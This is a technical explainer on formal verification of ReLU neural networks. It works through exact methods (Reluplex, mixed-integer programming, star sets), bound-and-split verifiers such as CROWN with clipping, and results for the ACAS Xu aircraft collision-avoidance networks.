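A weighted sum can prove some never-properties but not all. It works in the three-output example with L, R and C, where the average of L and R exceeds C by 0.2 everywhere. It fails if two rivals' margins over c are 1 and −3 at one input, and −3 and 1 at another. At each input, one of the rivals beats c, but no weighted average of the two margins is positive at both inputs.

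The remedy is to let the network calculate the right number itself, in a layer added after the scores:

- for always c, the minimum over the rivals j of m<sub>c,j</sub>(x)
- for never c, the maximum over the rivals j of m<sub>j,c</sub>(x)

In each case the property holds exactly when the number is positive throughout the region. ReLU units can compute both:

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a)

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

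Each formula combines two values into one, so combining four margins takes three extra units. For other allowed sets, we compute the margin of the best allowed output over the best forbidden one, which also takes three extra units when there are five outputs.

MathWorks uses the formula for the maximum to merge only the allowed advisories into one output. That leaves one other advisory to compare with it for property 3, two for property 7 and three for property 8, matching the query counts in the table above. Agate, a new tool in the 2026 competition, takes this idea furthest. Ladner and colleagues describe it as turning the network and its specification into a single model.

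The extra units add work for an exact solver, which may have to consider both states of each. A solver that accepts lists of inequalities can work without them. It handles a never-property as one query with four inequalities and an always-property as four separate queries, and the network keeps its original 300 hidden units.

### Deciding a query by cases

Only the ReLU units make a query hard. Once the state of every unit is fixed, each score is a linear function of the inputs, and the query becomes a list of linear equations and inequalities. Linear programming can then efficiently find a solution or show that none exists.

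The L, R, C example is small enough to work through by hand. The network has one input x, which ranges from −1 to 1, and two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). It issues the advisory with the highest score. A counterexample to "never C" is an x for which C ≥ L and C ≥ R.

| Case | L | R | C | C ≥ L requires | C ≥ R requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | −2x | 0 | −x − 0.2 | x ≥ 0.2 | x ≤ −0.2 |
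| x ≥ 0 | 0 | 2x | x − 0.2 | x ≥ 0.2 | x ≤ −0.2 |

Two units have four combinations of states, but they can both be active, or both inactive, only at x = 0, which the table already covers. No x in either case is both at least 0.2 and at most −0.2, so the query is UNSAT and the network never issues C.

The two inequalities must be in the same query. Each is true somewhere in the range, so separate queries would both return SAT without showing whether the network ever issues C.

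"Always L", by contrast, splits into two queries, R ≥ L and C ≥ L. Over the whole range, R ≥ L holds for every x ≥ 0, so the property fails. Over the smaller region from −1 to −0.1, only the case x ≤ 0 applies. In that case, R ≥ L requires x ≥ 0 and C ≥ L requires x ≥ 0.2, so both queries are UNSAT and the network always issues L there.

An aircraft network has 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, too many to work through one by one in this way. The exact methods described below differ mainly in how they avoid considering most of them.

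### Reluplex

Katz and colleagues built Reluplex on the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programming. Reluplex represents each hidden unit by two variables, b for the weighted sum that enters the unit and f for the value that leaves it. It keeps the linear equations for the weighted sums in a tableau, a table that expresses some of the variables in terms of the others. Every variable also has a lower and an upper bound, either of which may be infinite.

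The relation f = max(0, b) isn't linear, so it stays out of the tableau. Reluplex keeps a separate list of the pairs for which it must eventually be true, and lets it be false in the meantime. The search starts with every variable at zero and repeats the following steps:

1. If a variable is outside its bounds, move it back. If the tableau determines that variable from others, first swap its role with one that has room to move. If none has room, this branch of the search has no solution.
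2. If all variables are within their bounds but some pair is broken, meaning that f is not max(0, b), change b or f to repair it. This may push other variables out of bounds, which takes the search back to step 1.
3. If the same pair keeps breaking, split the search into two branches, one with the unit active (b ≥ 0) and one with it inactive (b ≤ 0). Katz and colleagues set the limit at five repairs.

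If all variables are within bounds and no pair is broken, their values describe a counterexample and the answer is SAT. If every branch ends without a solution, the answer is UNSAT.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has the same two hidden units as the L, R, C example. The first receives b<sub>1</sub> = x, the second receives b<sub>2</sub> = −x, and the output is y = f<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>. An x between 0 and 1 satisfies the query if it gives a y between 0.5 and 1.

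| Change | x | b<sub>1</sub> | f<sub>1</sub> | b<sub>2</sub> | f<sub>2</sub> | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y differs from f<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub> |
| raise f<sub>1</sub> | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f<sub>1</sub> should be max(0, b<sub>1</sub>) = 0 |
| raise b<sub>1</sub> | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b<sub>1</sub> differs from x |
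| raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b<sub>2</sub> differs from −x |
| lower b<sub>2</sub> | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

The answer is SAT, with x = 0.5, and Reluplex never had to split. (Strictly speaking, the tableau equations remain true throughout. Each contains an auxiliary variable that is supposed to be zero, and an equation that looks wrong in the table is one whose auxiliary variable has moved away from zero.)

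Reluplex also uses the tableau to tighten the bounds on variables. If the lower bound on some b rises above zero, that unit must be active, and if the upper bound falls below zero, it must be inactive. Either way, Reluplex doesn't need to split on it. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough for the tightened bounds to settle the rest.

Sometimes tightening pushes a variable's lower bound above its upper bound, which shows that the current branch is impossible. Reluplex then identifies which split led to the contradiction. If it is eight splits deep and the fifth caused the contradiction, it can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth without exploring their other branches.

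To encode the query for "never clear of conflict", Reluplex needs four new variables, each equal to one turn's score minus the score for clear of conflict, and each with a lower bound of zero. This adds four linear rows to the tableau and no new ReLU pairs. For an always-property, each of the four runs adds one such row.

Extra rows can even make the search shorter, because they leave fewer possible solutions. In the L, R, C example, write f<sub>1</sub> for ReLU(x) and f<sub>2</sub> for ReLU(−x). The two rows of the never-query are:

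C − L = f<sub>1</sub> − f<sub>2</sub> − 0.2 ≥ 0

C − R = f<sub>2</sub> − f<sub>1</sub> − 0.2 ≥ 0

Adding them gives −0.4 ≥ 0 for any f<sub>1</sub> and f<sub>2</sub>. The simplex steps alone therefore lead to UNSAT, with no splits or repaired pairs.

An UNSAT answer is trustworthy because no step can lose a counterexample. Swapping variables leaves the solutions of the equations unchanged, tightened bounds exclude only values that the equations rule out, and the two branches of a split together cover every value of b. Reluplex is complete because splitting on every unit would leave a finite number of ordinary linear programs. The limit on repairs guarantees that it eventually splits instead of repairing the same pair forever, provided that the simplex steps follow one of the known rules that prevent cycling.

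### Mixed-integer programming

General-purpose optimisation software can also answer these queries, if each ReLU unit comes with a variable that must be 0 or 1. Suppose that a unit's input z is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Wong gives the following encoding of y = ReLU(z), with a as the extra variable:

y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a), a = 0 or 1

If a = 1, the first and fourth conditions force y to equal z, so the unit is active. If a = 0, the second and third force y to be zero, and the first then requires z to be zero or negative. A unit needs no extra variable if the limits already determine whether it is active.

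The solver starts by letting the variable a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program, and then splits on the variables that come out fractional. This works best if the limits l and u are close to the true range. At z = 0, for example, the correct output is 0, but the relaxed problem allows y to be as high as 0.5 with limits of −1 and 1, and as high as 500 with limits of −1,000 and 1,000. Katz and colleagues used one very large constant in place of individual limits when they ran a commercial solver for comparison. In 2026 the competition's winning tool still used mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, according to Ladner and colleagues, but first calculated tight limits for every unit.

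Optimisation software can also look for the worst case, and the two requirements again need different calculations. To check "always c", it minimises c's margin over each rival in turn, and the property holds if all four minimums are positive. To check "never c", it finds the point where c comes closest to winning by maximising, in a single run, a new variable t that may not exceed any of c's four margins. The property holds if the largest possible t is negative. Neither calculation needs an extra 0-or-1 variable.

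### Star sets

Another exact approach first computes every combination of scores that the network can produce from the region, then checks the requirement against them. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues apply two such tools, NNV and nnenum, to the aircraft networks in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*. Both tools represent sets of values as stars. A star, of which a box is a simple example, consists of a centre, some direction vectors, and linear conditions on how far one may go along each vector.

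Multiplying by weights and adding constants turns a star into another star with a new centre and new vectors. If a ReLU unit's input has the same sign throughout the star, the star stays whole. Otherwise the method cuts the star in two where the input is zero, and sets the unit's output to zero in the part where the input is negative. After the last layer there may be many stars, which together contain exactly the scores that the network can produce.

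The remaining step is to intersect each star with the forbidden scores and use linear programming to test whether anything is left. For "never c", the forbidden scores form one flat-sided region, where c beats or ties all four rivals. For "always c", there are four regions, one for each rival, and all the intersections must be empty.

In the L, R, C example, the output set consists of two line segments. With scores listed in the order (L, R, C), the first runs from (2, 0, 0.8) to (0, 0, −0.2), and the second runs from (0, 0, −0.2) to (0, 2, 0.8). Neither segment touches the region where C is at least as large as both L and R. The second lies entirely where R is at least as large as L, so "always L" fails.

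Any point left in an intersection gives a counterexample, because the same distances along the vectors describe both the input and the scores it produces. Once a tool has computed the stars for a box, it can test any number of always-properties and never-properties on that box without going through the network again. However, each cut can double the number of stars.

VeriVITAL's *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, a worked example for NNV, follows these steps for property 3. NNV reads the VNN-LIB file, converts it into limits on the inputs and flat boundaries on the outputs, and compares the output stars with those boundaries. The example uses a faster variant whose stars may be larger than the true output set, so NNV can also return "unknown".

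### Why some queries defeat every known method

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding such queries is NP-complete. The first half of their proof shows that the problem is in NP, because one can check a counterexample quickly by running the network on it.

The other half shows that a fast method for network queries would also solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "p or not q or r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Katz and colleagues turn the formula into a network with one input per variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. "Not q" becomes 1 − q. For a clause whose three terms have the values q<sub>1</sub>, q<sub>2</sub> and q<sub>3</sub>, the network computes:

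y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q<sub>1</sub> − q<sub>2</sub> − q<sub>3</sub>)

A clause's result is 1 if at least one of its three terms is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the query is whether some input makes the sum equal n. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, such an input exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

But a network accepts fractions too. Setting every input to 0.5 would give each clause a total of 1.5 and a result of 1, so the query would be SAT even for a formula with no solution. To prevent this, the proof adds two units for each input x, with a small positive number ε:

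g(x) = ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

For inputs between 0 and 1, g equals ε at the two ends, is smaller everywhere else, and is zero in the middle. The published proof requires g to lie between 0 and ε, which is a slip, because x = 0.5 gives g = 0 and so meets the requirement. Requiring g to equal ε repairs the proof, since only x = 0 and x = 1 then meet it.

The theorem covers queries that join linear conditions on the inputs and outputs by "and". A never-query already has this form, because it combines the box's limits on the inputs with four inequalities between output scores. The negation of an always-property contains an "or", so the theorem applies to each of its four queries separately.

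A small change to the construction shows that both requirements are hard even for a network with only two outputs. Let T be the amount by which the clause sum falls short of n, plus the amounts by which the values of g fall short of ε. None of these amounts can be negative, so T is zero exactly when the input encodes a solution of the formula. Give output c the score T and the other output the score 0, with the lowest score winning. If the formula has a solution, c ties for first place at the input that encodes it, and if it has none, the other output wins everywhere. Deciding "never c", which for two outputs is the same as "always the other output", would therefore decide whether the formula has a solution.

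## Proving each requirement with bounds and splitting

A verifier can prove that a margin is always positive by computing a lower bound, a number that the margin can't go below anywhere in the box, instead of the exact minimum. If the lower bound is positive, one output beats the other throughout the box. If it is negative, either the margin goes negative somewhere or the bound is too loose. The verifier then splits the problem and bounds each part separately, which usually gives tighter bounds. The fastest current verifiers work this way, including α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition.

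### Interval bounds

The simplest method computes lower and upper limits for each unit, layer by layer, starting with the limits the box sets on the inputs. Adding the lowest possible value of every term in a unit's sum gives its lower limit, and adding the highest gives its upper limit. ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero.

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, which introduced a verifier called ReluVal, shows what this method loses. In its example, a small network computes a steering angle from a distance x between 4 and 6 and an approach angle y between 1 and 5:

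steering = ReLU(2x + 3y) − ReLU(x + y)

The requirement is that the steering angle never exceed 20. The first unit ranges from 11 to 27 and the second from 5 to 11, so interval arithmetic puts the output between 0 and 22, which is too wide to prove the requirement. But the output can't reach 22, because the first unit reaches 27 only at x = 6 and y = 5, while the second falls to 5 only at x = 4 and y = 1. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for both units depending on the same inputs, which is called the dependency problem. Both sums are always positive here, so the output is x + 2y, which lies between 6 and 16 and therefore meets the requirement.

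Splitting the box reduces the error. If we cut y at 3, interval arithmetic gives bounds of 2 to 16 for one half and 6 to 20 for the other, which proves the requirement.

The dependency problem also affects comparisons between advisories. Suppose the property is "always L" for the earlier L, R, C network, with x from −1 to −0.1. L ranges from 0.2 to 2 and C from −0.1 to 0.8, so comparing these ranges shows only that L − C is at least −0.6. Subtracting the formulas first gives L − C = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) + 0.2, which is at least 0.3. Verifiers therefore build the subtraction into the network's last layer and bound the margin directly.

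### Linear bounds

ReluVal reduces the dependency problem by carrying formulas in terms of the inputs, such as 2x + 3y, through the network. It can keep a unit's exact formula if the unit is active throughout the box. If the unit can switch, ReluVal replaces the formula for its lower bound with zero and may have to replace the one for its upper bound with a constant, which again loses the connection to the inputs.

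CROWN, the algorithm that gave α,β-CROWN its name, keeps that connection by enclosing the ReLU between two straight lines. If a unit's sum z can range from a negative l to a positive u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. To bound a margin from below, CROWN proceeds as follows:

1. Find limits l and u for every hidden unit, working forward one layer at a time.
2. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. Replace each output by its lower line if its weight is positive and by its upper line if its weight is negative.
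3. Substitute the formulas for the previous layer, and repeat until only the network's inputs remain.
4. Find the minimum of the resulting linear function over the box. This is its value at the centre, minus half the width of each input's range times the size of that input's coefficient.

Zhou and colleagues work through an example with two inputs, x<sub>1</sub> from −1 to 2 and x<sub>2</sub> from −2 to 1. The requirement is that f never be negative, where

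f = ReLU(z<sub>1</sub>) − ReLU(z<sub>2</sub>), with z<sub>1</sub> = x<sub>1</sub> − 7x<sub>2</sub> + 6 and z<sub>2</sub> = 5x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> − 7

Here z<sub>1</sub> ranges from −2 to 22 and z<sub>2</sub> from −13 to 5, so interval arithmetic gives f ≥ −5. Linear bounds with α = 1 give

f ≥ z<sub>1</sub> − 5(z<sub>2</sub> + 13)/18 = (78 − 7x<sub>1</sub> − 121x<sub>2</sub>)/18

The right-hand side is smallest at x<sub>1</sub> = 2 and x<sub>2</sub> = 1, where it is about −3.17. With α = 0, the bound would again be −5. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can search for a slope that gives a tighter bound. The version called α-CROWN does this by gradient ascent.

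Linear bounds take little computation because, according to *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021), they need only a single backward pass through the network, much like the one that computes gradients in training. The paper also explains that the result corresponds to a suboptimal solution of an optimisation problem, so more computation can often tighten the bounds.

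### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose, the verifier splits the problem. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, set out the usual procedure for splitting on ReLU states:

1. Put the whole problem in a queue.
2. Take a problem from the queue and compute its bound. If the bound is positive, that problem is settled.
3. Otherwise, choose a unit whose state isn't fixed yet. Add two new problems to the queue, one with the unit active and one with it inactive.
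4. If the queue is empty, the property holds.

Once every unit has a fixed state, the remaining problem is linear and can be decided exactly, so the procedure always ends. Verifiers also test candidate counterexamples along the way, such as the point where the linear bound is lowest. In the two-input example, that point is x<sub>1</sub> = 2, x<sub>2</sub> = 1, where z<sub>1</sub> = 1, z<sub>2</sub> = 2 and f = −1. The requirement is therefore false on the full box, even though Zhou and colleagues correctly prove it for the branch where the first unit is inactive.

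The order in which the verifier works through the queue matters much more when the property is false than when it is true, because proving a true property requires settling every branch anyway. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the first bound is −2.1 and the two branches have bounds of −2 and −1.8. Reaching a real counterexample takes seven bound computations if the verifier handles problems in order of arrival, but five if it starts with the branch at −2, which looks more likely to contain one. On image classifiers, the paper's method was up to 80 times faster than existing tools, with the largest gains on false properties.

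Splitting usually improves the bound, but not always, because α,β-CROWN searches for new slopes in each branch and may find worse ones. On five networks, Ren and colleagues found that a branch's bound was no worse than that of the problem it was split from in 96.6 to 99.9% of cases. They used this to fix several units at once and skip many intermediate problems, which cut average verification time by 17 to 30%.

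### One bound for each rival

The verifier can prove "always c" directly by computing a lower bound on c's margin over each rival. The property holds if all of these bounds are positive. For "always L" between −1 and −0.1, the bounds are 0.2 for the margin over R and 0.3 for the margin over C. If only one bound is negative, only that rival needs more work. The verifier reuses the limits on the hidden units for every rival, so checking four rivals takes less than four times as long as checking one.

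For "never c", the corresponding method would look for one rival whose margin over c has a positive lower bound. Finding one proves the property. But the property can hold even when no such rival exists. The same network is an example for x from −1 to 1, where L − C simplifies to 0.2 − x and R − C to 0.2 + x. Each has a true minimum of −0.8, so even exact bounds on the separate margins can't prove "never C".

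One remedy is to split the box until a single rival beats c throughout each part. In this example, one cut at x = 0 is enough.

Splitting works in general, given enough time. Suppose the best rival always leads c by at least δ, and no margin changes by more than K per unit of distance. Then the best rival at the centre of a box stays ahead of c throughout the box, provided every point is less than δ/K from the centre. The bounds must also be tight enough to prove this, but they tighten as the boxes shrink. Splitting may take many boxes, especially along the boundary where the best rival changes.

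### Mixing the margins

A verifier can sometimes avoid splitting by bounding a weighted average of the rivals' margins. Choose weights w<sub>j</sub> that are zero or more and add up to 1. An average can't exceed its largest member, so at every x

Σ w<sub>j</sub> m<sub>j,c</sub>(x) ≤ max<sub>j</sub> m<sub>j,c</sub>(x)

If the left side is positive throughout the box, so is the right side, which means at every point some rival beats c. The proof doesn't have to identify the rival.

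As noted earlier, equal weights work in the L, R, C example:

½(0.2 − x) + ½(0.2 + x) = 0.2

This proves "never C" without a split, but the verifier has to combine the margins before bounding them. Bounding each margin separately and averaging the results gives −0.8. In the combined formula the ReLU terms cancel, so even interval arithmetic gives 0.2.

But one set of weights has to work for the entire box, and sometimes no set does. Taking the minimum over x on both sides of the inequality, and then the best weights on the left, gives

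max<sub>w</sub> min<sub>x</sub> Σ w<sub>j</sub> m<sub>j,c</sub>(x) ≤ min<sub>x</sub> max<sub>j</sub> m<sub>j,c</sub>(x)

The right side is the smallest lead that the best rival ever has over c. The best mixture can never show a larger lead than that, and it may show a much smaller one. Consider another network with these margins over C, again for x from −1 to 1:

L − C = 0.2 + 0.8 ReLU(−x) − 3.2 ReLU(x)

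R − C = 0.2 + 0.8 ReLU(x) − 3.2 ReLU(−x)

L beats C by at least 0.2 whenever x ≤ 0, and R does so whenever x ≥ 0, so "never C" holds. Suppose L's margin over C has weight w and R's has weight 1 − w. At x = 1 the margins are −3 and 1, so their weighted sum is 1 − 4w, which is positive only if w is below 0.25. At x = −1 the sum is 4w − 3, which is positive only if w is above 0.75, so no fixed weights work at both points. Equal weights are the best choice, but they give a minimum of −1, although the true worst-case lead of the better of L and R over C is 0.2.

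A single cut at 0 solves the problem, with all the weight on L in the left half and on R in the right half.

The midpoint of a box won't usually fall in such a convenient place. If x runs from −1 to 0.8 instead, a verifier that always cuts at the midpoint and looks for a single winning rival needs four cuts. Mixing reduces this to two, at −0.1 and 0.35:

| Part | Weight on L | Weight on R | Smallest value of the mixture |
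|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.28 |
| −0.1 to 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.008 |
| 0.35 to 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.48 |

The mixture helps in the middle part, where the winning rival changes.

If the property is true, suitable weights always exist after enough splits on ReLU states. Once every unit has a fixed state in a part, the margins are linear on that part, so the two sides of the last inequality are equal by a standard minimax theorem.

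### Adding a maximum layer

The verifier can also bound the output of the maximum layer described earlier. With linear bounds this turns out to be closely related to mixing. For two margins a and b, the layer computes a + ReLU(b − a). If b − a can have either sign, replacing the ReLU by its lower line gives

max(a, b) ≥ a + α(b − a) = (1 − α)a + αb

The slope α is the weight on b, so a verifier that optimises its slopes also searches for good mixture weights. A tool that fixes the slope at 0 or 1 compares c with only one rival. In the first L, R, C example, α = 0.5 gives the bound of 0.2. With four rivals, three such units can produce any mixture of the four margins.

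The verifier can also split the region by fixing the state of the added layer's ReLU, which separates the inputs according to which rival is ahead. In the second example R − L equals 4x, so the split falls at x = 0, even if the range of x isn't centered there. To benefit fully, the verifier has to turn that condition on the scores into limits on the inputs.

### Shrinking the box with all the inequalities

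*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou et al.) uses conditions on the scores to remove parts of the box that can't contain a counterexample. It is especially useful for a query such as "never clear of conflict", whose four inequalities must all hold at the same input.

The verifier already has a linear lower bound on each turn's margin over clear of conflict. At any counterexample, all four margins are zero or less, so their lower bounds must be too. This gives four linear conditions, and the verifier can discard any part of the box where at least one of them fails.

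Relaxed clipping keeps the remaining region a box by tightening the limits of one input at a time. Suppose every counterexample must satisfy a<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + … + a<sub>n</sub>x<sub>n</sub> + h ≤ 0, where a<sub>1</sub> is positive. This condition allows the largest x<sub>1</sub> when each of the other terms is as small as its input's range permits. If those smallest terms add up to s, no counterexample can have x<sub>1</sub> above −(s + h)/a<sub>1</sub>. If a<sub>1</sub> is negative, the same calculation gives a lower limit.

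The second example shows how much this can achieve. On the range from −1 to 1, with a slope of 1 for the lower lines, the linear bounds are

L − C ≥ −1.4 − 2.4x

R − C ≥ −1.4 + 2.4x

A counterexample needs both right-hand sides to be zero or less, so x must lie between −0.583 and 0.583. On this smaller range the linear bounds are tighter, so the verifier can recompute them and clip again:

| Round | Where a counterexample could still be |
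|---|---|
| start | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | −0.583 to 0.583 |
| 2 | −0.306 to 0.306 |
| 3 | −0.120 to 0.120 |
| 4 | nowhere |

Four rounds prove "never C" without any splits or mixtures. Neither inequality alone could prove it, because C beats L when x is above 0.0625 and beats R when x is below −0.0625.

For an always-property, the verifier must clip separately for each rival, because a counterexample needs to satisfy only one of the inequalities. Suppose one rival beats c only at the left end of a range and another only at the right end. No point satisfies both inequalities, so clipping with both would leave nothing, and the verifier would "prove" a false property. Zhou and colleagues describe using several bounds jointly for conditions of the form f<sub>1</sub>(x) ≥ 0, f<sub>2</sub>(x) ≥ 0, and so on. If those are the conditions to be proved, they have the structure of an always-property, and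 using their bounds jointly would be unsound.

A more precise variant of the method, complete clipping, uses the conditions to tighten the limits on hidden units directly. It solves a small optimisation problem for each limit, exactly if there is one condition and approximately if there are several. A special-purpose GPU routine does this about 880 times faster than a commercial solver restricted to ten steps. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023) had already used conditions on the outputs to tighten the limits on hidden units in α,β-CROWN.

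Zhou and colleagues tested the method on the competition's ACAS Xu queries:

| Method | Subproblems | Total time (seconds) | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN without clipping | 7,154,387 | 281 | 138 |
| relaxed clipping | 3,124,100 | 151 | 139 |
| relaxed clipping, applied after each split | 2,557,715 | 150 | 139 |
| complete clipping | 1,533,068 | 169 | 139 |

Complete clipping left the fewest subproblems, but it took longer overall because each one required more work.

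Most of the gain came from two hard queries. One accounted for 5.5 million of the original 7.2 million subproblems, and clipping cut its time from 19 seconds to about 3. The other timed out without clipping but took less than 10 seconds with it. The average times suggest that the 281 seconds include about 120 for this query. On the remaining queries, the average time stayed at about one second, even though the number of subproblems fell by roughly half. Clipping therefore helps mainly on the rare queries that would otherwise take very long.

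### Splitting inputs or ReLU states

ReluVal splits the inputs, not the ReLU states. It first tries to prove the property over a box of inputs with symbolic bounds. If that fails, it tests the box's midpoint as a possible counterexample and, if the property holds there, cuts the box in half. To choose which input to cut, it estimates how strongly each one can affect the output, multiplies that by the width of the input's range, and picks the input with the largest product. If the output can only rise, or only fall, as an input increases, ReluVal checks just the two ends of that input's range.

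ReluVal's developers report that it was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex on the aircraft networks, but the gains varied widely. The time for property 6, which requires the advisory "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away, fell from 61 hours to 47 seconds. The time for property 2, which only forbids ranking "clear of conflict" last, fell from about 34 hours to 33 hours.

Input splitting suits these networks because they have only five inputs, whereas splitting on ReLU states could require 2<sup>300</sup> branches in the worst case. Halving every input's range three times gives 2<sup>15</sup> = 32,768 small boxes, which a computer can check quickly and in parallel. Each cut also tightens the bounds on many hidden units, and in a small box most units stay either active or inactive throughout.

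With images, splitting on hidden units works better than splitting on inputs. A small colour image in the competition has 3,072 inputs, so halving every range once would give 2<sup>3072</sup> boxes, and halving only one range barely tightens the bound. The last step of the CROWN calculation lowers the bound from its value at the centre by an amount that depends on the width of every input's range. If all inputs matter equally, halving one range out of five removes a tenth of that drop, while halving one out of 3,072 removes about one part in 6,000. Fixing the state of an influential hidden unit removes that unit's entire approximation error, however many pixels feed into it.

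On a handwritten-digit network with 784 inputs, ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 images robust when each pixel could change by at most 1, but only 721 when the limit was 2. For larger changes, the proportion fell quickly and more runs timed out.

Whether splitting inputs is practical depends on how many inputs vary, not on the size of the network. The 2026 competition included image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. Ladner and colleagues report that PyRAT, which came third, splits inputs on small problems and ReLU states on larger networks, while CORA, which came sixth, splits both.

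## What was proved and refuted on the collision-avoidance networks

The best verifiers can now prove or refute all ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote for the ACAS Xu networks within two minutes per query, and usually within seconds. The networks satisfy most of the requirements about which advisory they issue. The great majority of the failures come from property 2, which only forbids ranking the clear-of-conflict advisory last.

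### The properties and their boxes

Properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 each require the network to always issue a given advisory, while properties 3 and 4 require it to never issue a given one. Property 7 forbids two advisories, and property 8 requires the network to issue one of two. Properties 1 and 2 don't restrict which advisory the network issues.

The boxes are often much narrower than the one-line descriptions suggest. Property 3 is usually summarised as "the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship". Its limits are:

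- distance from 1,500 to 1,800 feet
- angle to the intruder from −0.06 to 0.06 radians, or within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead
- intruder's relative heading from 3.10 to π radians, or within about 2.4 degrees of directly opposite
- ownship's speed from 980 to 1,200 feet per second
- intruder's speed from 960 to 1,200 feet per second

Property 3 covers two aircraft a third of a mile apart, flying almost straight at each other, both at close to the speed of sound. They will meet in less than a second. A strong turn started then would move the ownship sideways by little more than 20 feet, so the property tests whether the network detects the danger, not whether its advice could still help. The property's input box fills about one forty-millionth of the network's input space.

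### The results of 2017

Reluplex gave these results:

| Property | Kind | Networks | Result | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | score limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 394,517 for the 41 proofs |
| 2 | never ranked last | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 82,882 |
| 3 | never issued | 42 | all proved | 28,156 |
| 4 | never issued | 42 | all proved | 12,475 |
| 7 | neither of two issued | 1 | timed out | – |
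| 8 | one of two issued | 1 | refuted | 40,102 |
| 5 | always issued | 1 | proved | 19,355 |
| 6 | always issued | 1 | proved | 180,288 |
| 9 | always issued | 1 | proved | 99,634 |
| 10 | always issued | 1 | proved | 19,944 |

Property 9 is in one respect the most demanding of the four always-properties, because the network must switch from a weak right advisory to a strong left one, and these networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. Reluplex took almost 28 hours to prove that the network makes this switch throughout the box.

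The counterexample to property 8 was an input at which the network disagreed with the lookup table it was trained to copy. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network. Reluplex timed out on property 7.

The proof of property 6 covers only intruders whose heading is within 0.005 radians (less than a third of a degree) of directly opposite to the ownship's. Its input box is about one two-thousandth of the input space. Katz and colleagues describe the result more broadly, as showing that the network always advises clear of conflict if the intruder is far enough away. The other three always-properties also restrict heading, to slices of 0.005 or 0.01 radians. None of these proofs covers, for example, a distant intruder crossing from the side.

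### Comparing the running times

Reluplex took an average of 11 minutes per network for property 3 and 5 minutes for property 4, but between 5 and 50 hours for each always-property. The boxes and the networks also differ, so the type of property alone may not explain the gap.

Property 6's box is about 20,000 times larger than property 3's, and size matters a great deal. Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness, which is an always-property on a box around one point, using a single network and five points. Around one of these points, the proof took 6 seconds when each input could vary by 0.01 and 14,560 seconds when it could vary by 0.1. The network, the centre and the kind of requirement were the same each time. (Around three of the five points the advisory stayed the same at every size up to 0.1. Around the other two it stayed the same at 0.025 but not at 0.05.)

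Box size only partly explains the running times. Property 5 has a smaller box than property 3 but took 29 times as long as the average property 3 query. It needs four comparisons between advisories, whereas property 3 needs one combined query. Katz and colleagues also ran property 5 on only one network, which may have been hard to verify.

A fairer comparison comes from the ReluVal paper, *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*. Its property 11 is the fixed-rival version of "never clear of conflict" mentioned earlier, in which strong right must beat clear of conflict. It uses the same box and network as property 5 and follows from that property, so it had to be true. In the paper's runs, Reluplex took 4,395 seconds for property 11 and 23,213 seconds for property 5, while ReluVal took 28 and 217 seconds. Property 5, the always-property, thus took five to eight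 times as long, which is close to what one would expect from four comparisons instead of one.

That is only one example, and it favours the never-property because the same advisory scores better than clear of conflict throughout the box. If different advisories did so at different points, the never-property could be slower to prove than the always-property.

### The failures of property 2

Katz and colleagues tested Property 2 on 36 networks, all for situations in which the previous advisory was a turn, and it failed on 35 of them. They later judged this behaviour acceptable. They explain that the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so a network may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is very far away.

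This explains why clear of conflict might not come first, but property 2 fails only if clear of conflict comes last. If the previous advisory was weak left, a bias towards repeating it would move weak left to the top, but wouldn't explain why the network also ranks strong right above clear of conflict. Perhaps the networks are inaccurate about the order of the advisories below the top one, which would matter only if the system also uses those advisories' scores.

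A counterexample proves that a network and a requirement disagree, but not which of them is wrong. For property 8, Katz and colleagues could consult the lookup table, which showed that the network was wrong. For property 2, they kept the network and excused the violation.

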